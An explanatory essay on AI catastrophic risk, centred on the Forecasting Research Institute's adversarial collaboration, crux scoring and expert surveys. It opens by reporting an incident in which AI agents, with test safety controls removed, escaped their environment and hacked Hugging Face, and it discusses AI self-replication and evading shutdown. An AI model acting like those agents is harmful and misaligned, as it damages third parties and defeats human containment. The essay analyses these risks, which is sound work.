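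OpenAI had removed the safety controls itself. Kaplan thinks this was reasonable in a test, but compares it to cutting a car's brake line and then watching the car crash. The comparison is fair about who was responsible, but less helpful in explaining what happened, because these agents found and carried out an attack that nobody had planned, whereas a car without brakes keeps going in the same direction.

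He also objects to the picture of a thousand hostile experts joining forces, because the agents were one program running many times in parallel. That usefully corrects the headlines, but the coordination is no less important. Identical copies soon have different information because each works on a different problem, and the messages let them share what they had found. If anything, one program that can become a thousand cooperating attackers is more worrying than a thousand separate programs, because a single mistake is enough to release it.

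Kaplan's main claim is that the agents did not "break out", because the test environment failed. He may well be right that better engineers would have prevented the incident. But a bad environment only explains how the agents could reach the outside world, not how they were able to break into another company. GPT-4, running in the same environment in 2023, would almost certainly have achieved nothing. The incident required both negligence and greater capability, so evidence of negligence is not evidence against greater capability.

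Kaplan and the proponents still disagree about whether the danger will grow or fall. Kaplan compares AI to products such as children's toys, whose makers correct a choking hazard once they discover it. On that view, engineers will learn from incidents like this one and the danger will fall. Proponents expect containment to get harder with each generation, because a more capable agent can find faults that its makers have missed. Repeated incidents despite serious efforts at containment would support the proponents, while a long period without any, as models kept improving, would support Kaplan. OpenAI reports that the time its researchers spend on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, with much of the growth after the attack.

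### Does serious harm require superintelligence?

The measurements support some fears much more than others. Cyber ability has risen about as fast as general capability, and agents have used it against a real company. The individual skills needed for self-replication have also risen steeply, though only in simplified tests. In biology, nobody has yet shown that AI makes a beginner much more dangerous in a real laboratory. Averaging these results into a single level of danger would be a mistake, because biological and cyber attacks require different skills and defences.

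None of the systems in these tests was superintelligent. The agents that attacked Hugging Face could not have done most office jobs reliably, but they caused a serious security incident. A criminal with similar agents could target hospitals or a power company. Kaplan acknowledged to Mounk that AI systems can be misused and do a lot of damage. Pinker also takes cyber attacks and bioterrorism seriously, though he rejects the idea of superintelligence.

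The warnings of November 2026 cover harms of very different sizes. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board who was speaking for himself. He sees "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people, or of the overthrow of a government. Cotra describes AI systems that could easily defeat human civilisation in a conflict, but she expects them to come from a feedback loop in which AI improves AI. According to Mother Jones, even most people who fear such outcomes think the extreme risks are more likely a few years away.

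A mass-casualty disaster could happen without Cotra's feedback loop if someone used AI to attack essential services, or if a model gave a skilled biologist enough help. Neither has happened yet, and the evidence for the first is considerably better than for the second. The claim that AI could defeat civilisation is much larger, because it requires an AI that could keep winning after people had noticed the danger and begun to shut down its computers. No published test comes close to measuring that ability.

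## Why shared evidence does not settle it: a forecasting experiment and expert surveys

Nobody can yet test whether an AI could defeat civilisation, so any probability we give it is a forecast. Well-informed people who have seen much the same evidence give forecasts that differ by more than a factor of 100. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict uncertain events, brought 22 such people together to find out why.

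### Eight weeks of argument

The institute ran a forecasting tournament in 2022. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would drive humanity extinct by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much, and some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never seen good versions of the arguments for AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the follow-up, an adversarial collaboration in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds.

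The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field well. The institute found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. Participants argued in an online forum and in regular one-to-one video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

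They were forecasting whether an existential catastrophe would happen by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

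The debate explains little of even this small change. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because of how governments and the public were reacting to AI just after GPT-4 came out. The remaining gap also doesn't depend on whether a few people would survive in remote places. When the institute asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median forecast was 32% among the concerned participants and 1% among the sceptics.

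In a survey at the end, each side summarised the other's best arguments much as the other side would have. Both knew, for instance, that sceptics distrust long chains of reasoning without real examples, and that concerned participants think nobody knows how to control the goals of a very capable system. The preparation was somewhat one-sided, because the institute gave the sceptics a reading list on AI risk and arranged sessions for them with experts. If the sceptics had doubted the risk mainly because they didn't know the arguments, this preparation should have shifted their views.

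Academics who try the same method on other subjects don't often convert each other. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that about 34% of participants said their beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. Those academics usually have an experiment to run, whereas the AI forecasters had mostly arguments, and the outcome they disagreed about may be decades away. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), published in *Risk Analysis*, presents the forecasters' work as an exploration of the method's limits.

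### How to score a crux

The participants' main task was to find cruxes, questions whose answers would change their view of the larger question. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas, and the institute collected forecasts on the most promising. Nearly all of these questions had a deadline of 2030.

A good crux is a question whose answer is uncertain and would change forecasts of catastrophe. To score one, the researchers ask a participant for her current probability of catastrophe, the probability that the answer is yes, and her probability of catastrophe if the answer is yes. From these they can calculate her probability of catastrophe if the answer is no, because the two possible forecasts, weighted by the probability of each answer, must average to her current one.

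Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can replicate itself and avoid shutdown, which would raise her forecast to 28%. If it doesn't, her forecast must fall to (0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28)/0.65, or 15.7%. She therefore has a 35% chance of moving up by 8 points and a 65% chance of moving down by 4.3 points, an average move of 5.6 points.

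The researchers don't score the move in points, because they think a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. They use a logarithmic measure. If *p* is the old forecast and *q* the new one, the information gained is

*q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

They calculate this for a yes answer and a no answer, then weight the results by 35% and 65%. With logarithms to base 10, Alice's question scores 0.0045. A crystal ball that told her for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would score 0.217, so her question scores about 2% as much. That is close to the score of the concerned group's best questions.

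Sceptics can expect their forecasts to move even less, for a mathematical reason. Someone whose forecast is 0.1% can see at most a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%. A 20% chance would by itself bring the average of their possible later forecasts to 0.2%, which is higher than their current one. Anyone with a very low forecast has to expect it to stay low, so a sceptic who expects to remain one isn't necessarily stubborn.

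### The questions that would narrow or widen the gap

For all 121 pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant, the institute also calculated how much each answer would reduce their disagreement. The last column below gives the result for the median pair. A minus sign means the disagreement would grow.

| Question (by 2030 unless stated) | Chance of yes, concerned | Chance of yes, sceptics | Disagreement removed |
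|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 5.4% |
| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 2.1% |
| The compute needed for a leading benchmark result falls 100-fold within a month | 15% | 2% | 1.4% |
| AI solves one of several famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | −1.6% |
| World output grows by more than 15% in a year (by 2070) | 43% | 2% | −5.3% |
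| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 3% | −10.3% |

With only 22 participants, small differences in the last column mean little. But the question about METR was the best crux by a wide margin, ranking first for 49 of the 121 pairs, counting both versions the institute asked.

Even so, learning whether METR finds the dangerous abilities would remove only about a twentieth of the disagreement on average. Blake, a sceptic, gave catastrophe a 0.20% chance, and Yael, a concerned participant, gave it 22.9% (both names are aliases). If METR finds the abilities, Blake's estimate would rise to 0.22% and Yael's to 30.5%, widening the gap between them from 22.7 points to 30.3. If METR does not find them, Blake's estimate would hardly change and Yael's would fall to 19.4%, narrowing the gap to 19.2 points. Both think METR probably won't find them, so on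 average the gap shrinks by about a point, mainly because Yael would become less worried.

Some sceptics would react more strongly than Blake. The median sceptic's forecast would rise tenfold to 1% if METR found those abilities, but that sceptic saw only a 1% chance that METR would find them.

Answers to the question about alignment researchers, who study how to make AI pursue the aims people intend, show how little each side trusts the other's authorities. The median concerned participant's forecast would drop to 6% if those researchers became less worried, while seven of the nine sceptics who answered would not change their forecasts. For each side, the most informative question with a 2030 deadline was whether people like themselves would change their minds. This needn't be mere conformity, because if someone whose reasoning you trust changes her mind, that suggests she has seen good evidence.

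Several often-discussed signs, including faster American economic growth and a law requiring tests before release, would not change the median member's estimate of the risk in either group. Ten participants thought very fast growth in the world economy would make catastrophe more likely and eight thought it would make catastrophe less likely, since such growth might mean either that AI had become dangerously powerful or that people had learned to control it.

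### Closer answers over a thousand years

At a participant's suggestion, the institute asked about a wider set of bad outcomes caused by AI over a longer period. These included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 on a 10-point scale.

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
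| None of these outcomes by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

(The columns needn't add up to 100%, because each figure is a separate median.)

The concerned group gave a 40% chance of at least one such outcome, and the sceptics gave 30%. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, concluded that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe in the next thousand years. The agreement is less impressive than it seems, because the institute had changed both the deadline and the list of outcomes. Nobody has a record of accurate forecasts over centuries, and most evidence about forecasting skill concerns questions that close within two years. But the answers show that many of the sceptics don't regard AI as harmless, and one wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

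The two groups also agreed about how capable AI would become. The sceptics saw a 90% chance that AI would exceed people's cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the concerned group saw an 88% chance. These sceptics therefore accept most of what the first three premises are meant to establish. They disagree with the concerned group about what such a system could do and whether it would want to do harm. The median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics.

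Over those four centuries, the sceptics expected obstacles much like the ones Narayanan and Kapoor describe. A few important tasks might still need people, robots might improve more slowly than software, and companies or governments might choose not to deploy the most powerful systems. The sceptics put the probability of this last outcome by 2100 at about 20%, while the concerned group put it at 4%. So, at least for people like these, much of the capability dispute is about the power premise. Pinker and LeCun would object to an earlier step in the argument.

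### Which questions already have answers

Most of the questions have deadlines in 2030, and although a question can resolve yes before its deadline, it can't resolve no until the deadline passes. This matters for the METR question because a no would bring the sides together. The UK AI Security Institute's tests of self-replication don't resolve that question, which requires realistic conditions and success at avoiding shutdown. If no qualifying event happens, the concerned group should become slightly less worried as the deadline approaches.

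The mathematical question has probably resolved yes. The question was whether AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of the unsolved problems on David Hilbert's list of 1900, or one of the Millennium Prize problems. The Riemann Hypothesis is on both lists. A panel would still have to decide whether the key pieces of the proof came from prompting Claude or from Alpöge himself. The sceptics' forecast was slightly better here, since they gave this result a 20% chance and the concerned group gave it 10%.

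In 2023 the participants also said how such a result would affect their forecasts of the risk. The concerned group's median forecast would be 20% if the result occurred and about 24% if it did not, while the sceptics' would be 0.12% and 0.10%. Both groups had therefore expected the achievement that led Wang to announce the arrival of superintelligence to barely change their forecasts.

But people may not know how they will react. Participants spent only about ten minutes on this question and most of the others. The institute asked some questions twice, first for a quick answer and then for a slower one. On one of these, about two escalating disasters caused by AI, the concerned group's median forecast if the answer turned out to be yes was 37% when they answered quickly and 17% when they took about an hour. Concerned participants also said that new policies would hardly affect their forecasts,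 although several had just lowered theirs because governments were paying attention.

The Hugging Face attack also bears on another question in the experiment, about whether a developer would disable one of its own expensive systems after the system had sought power. Autonomous hacking counts as seeking power under the rules, but it is debatable whether stopping the agents in one test counts as disabling the system. The concerned group gave a 30% chance of a yes and the sceptics gave 5%, so a yes would favour the concerned group's expectations.

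Forecasts of capability have also moved. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts in 2030, but AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in 2025. In the spring of 2026 the institute asked a different panel when AI would outperform even very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, so the superforecasters no longer gave the later date. But these were different people answering a question about timing, so the result doesn't show whether the 22 participants now think catastrophe more likely.

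### Multiplying the premises

The sceptics' most common argument was that extinction requires many things to go wrong. Small differences in the probability given to each step therefore produce a large difference in the probability of the conclusion. Someone who gives each of the four premises a probability of 0.95 gets 0.81 for all four together and expects the conclusion to be true, while someone who gives each 0.7 gets 0.24 and expects it to be false.

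The same arithmetic could produce the gap in the experiment. If catastrophe needs ten steps, a forecast of 20% corresponds to an average probability of 85% per step, and a forecast of 0.12% to an average of 51%. Two people who differed by that much on a single step could debate it without thinking they disagreed very much.

When people multiply the probabilities of several premises, they often judge each premise on its own instead of assuming the earlier ones are true. That ignores anything that would make several of them true together. Suppose there is an even chance that proponents are right about what intelligence is, and that each of the four premises has a probability of 0.95 if they are right and 0.45 if they are wrong. Each premise is then 70% likely on its own, and multiplying the four probabilities gives 24%. But the probability that all four are true is the average of 0.95⁴ and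 0.45⁴, or about 43%.

Splitting a claim into steps can also lower the probability people assign to it without adding any information. Someone who is 90% sure of a claim might break it into five steps and give each 90%, since that sounds confident, but the product is only 59%. To stay at 90% overall, she would have to give each step about 98%, and many people are reluctant to use numbers so close to certainty.

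Concerned participants applied the sceptics' method to survival instead of catastrophe. They said that for humanity to survive, researchers must solve alignment, companies must use the solution, and governments must restrain the rest. If four such conditions each have a probability of 0.7, humanity has only a 24% chance of survival. One participant called the two styles "default-success" and "default-failure". Whichever outcome a person breaks into steps will look unlikely, so the number of steps doesn't show which outcome is the default. A forecaster can check for this problem by calculating both probabilities this way and seeing whether they add up to 100%.

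### What the surveys asked

Surveys reach many more people than the experiment did, but their results depend heavily on the wording. The largest well-known series comes from the research project AI Impacts, where Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Different groups were asked slightly different questions. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power was 5%. When the question specified that the cause would be people's inability to control the AI, the median was 10%.

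The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. Naming a cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine. In the same survey, the wording of the question had an even larger effect on forecasts of timing. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but they didn't give a 50% chance of every occupation being automated until 2116. A figure of 5% from these researchers is therefore good evidence that many take the danger seriously, but it is not a reliable estimate of the probability. Only about 15% of those invited took part, and people with strong views may have been more willing to answer.

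In 2025 Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts about the arguments themselves, and 78% agreed or strongly agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely could still agree with this, including the sceptic who called 1% a high risk. The respondents fell into two clusters, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and another that saw it as an agent people may not be able to control.

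A University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers asked about AI in general, and a little over half thought its benefits outweighed its risks. This doesn't contradict the other surveys, because a person can expect AI to do more good than harm overall and still see a 5% chance of disaster. Like the AAAI survey on scaling, it is often cited as evidence on a question it didn't cover.

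### Different starting points

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann that makes the persistence of the gap look puzzling. Under the theorem, rational people can't go on disagreeing about a probability if they have the same priors (their probabilities before seeing the evidence in question) and their current estimates are common knowledge between them. The paper adds that the assumption of identical priors is doubtful in practice, and for an unprecedented event it is very doubtful.

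People with different priors can update correctly on the same evidence and still end up further apart. Under Bayes' rule, they multiply their odds by how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose some evidence is ten times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. A concerned person who starts at 20% has odds of 1 to 4, which become 10 to 4, or about 71%. A sceptic who starts at 0.12% rises only to about 1.2%. The gap between them grows from about 20 percentage points to about 70, even though they agree on how strong the evidence is. To reach 20%, the sceptic would need evidence about 200 times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't.

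The two groups based their priors on different comparisons. The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly and that predictions of technological disaster usually fail, as when people feared that computers would fail at the start of the year 2000. The concerned participants compared AI to the arrival of humans, after which most large mammals died out on several continents. The sceptics' comparison is weak because earlier technologies could not make their own plans, and the other is weak because people build AI and can test it, which the mammals could not do with humans.

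Aaronson named two ways of thinking after the first months of the Covid pandemic. In "February 2020" mode, people expect ordinary life to continue because it nearly always has. In "March 2020" mode, they accept that a fast-growing trend has disrupted it. The labels describe the two groups well, but they favour the alarmed side because they come from a case in which alarm was justified. Someone who had switched to March mode at every new outbreak since 2000 would usually have been wrong. Epidemiologists in 2020 also knew how the virus spread and could count the cases, whereas nobody can measure how close AI is to causing a catastrophe.

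*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, questions whether a single probability can express this kind of uncertainty. If you know that one side of a die has a star, three others might have one, and the last two are blank, the chance of rolling a star is at least 1 in 6 but could be as high as 4 in 6. CSET proposes reporting both numbers, known as belief and plausibility. Some of the gap between the sceptics' 0.12% and the concerned participants' 20% might exist because the sceptics reported something like belief and the concerned participants something closer to plausibility. This can't explain the whole gap, because the sceptics also gave positive reasons to expect humanity to survive, such as the difficulty of killing everyone.

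### Unfamiliarity, selection and interests

Proponents often suspect that sceptics don't know the arguments, and Field's survey gives this some support. Only 21% of the experts he surveyed had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that gaining resources and avoiding being switched off would be useful to systems with very different goals. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas. But this may be because worried people read more about AI safety, not because reading about it makes people worry. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration learned the arguments thoroughly and hardly changed their minds. There were only 11 of them, chosen partly because they had already explained their doubts well in writing, so other sceptics might be easier to persuade.

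Groups can differ in their views because of who joins them, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 10% of AI researchers are very worried about catastrophe, and worried researchers are ten times as likely as others to take up safety work. Then 53% of safety researchers will be very worried, even if the work teaches them nothing about the risk. Leading laboratories attract people who expect their methods to succeed, as Ó hÉigeartaigh observed about the AAAI survey, and universities keep more of the doubters. The concerned group's expertise is therefore weaker evidence for its view than it would be if its members had entered the field with no opinion. The same is true of LeCun's and Marcus's expertise, since each has spent years on an alternative to the approach he criticises.

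Both sides also accuse each other of having interests in the outcome. A company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also advertising it, and strict rules may hurt its smaller rivals more than they hurt the company. A company that dismisses the danger may hope to avoid rules altogether. Safety organisations raise money from donors who think the risk is large, while a well-known sceptic would lose some of his reputation if he changed his mind. These motives are good reasons to check a person's claims, particularly about unpublished results, but they don't show which claims are false. Since some motives favour high forecasts and others favour low ones, we also can't use them to work out whether the average forecast is too high or too low.

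Self-interest probably explains little of the gap in the institute's experiment. The published report does not name the participants, and the institute paid them by the hour regardless of what they forecast. Still, a safety researcher might find it hard to conclude that her work was unnecessary, and a superforecaster might be reluctant to give up habits that had made him successful.
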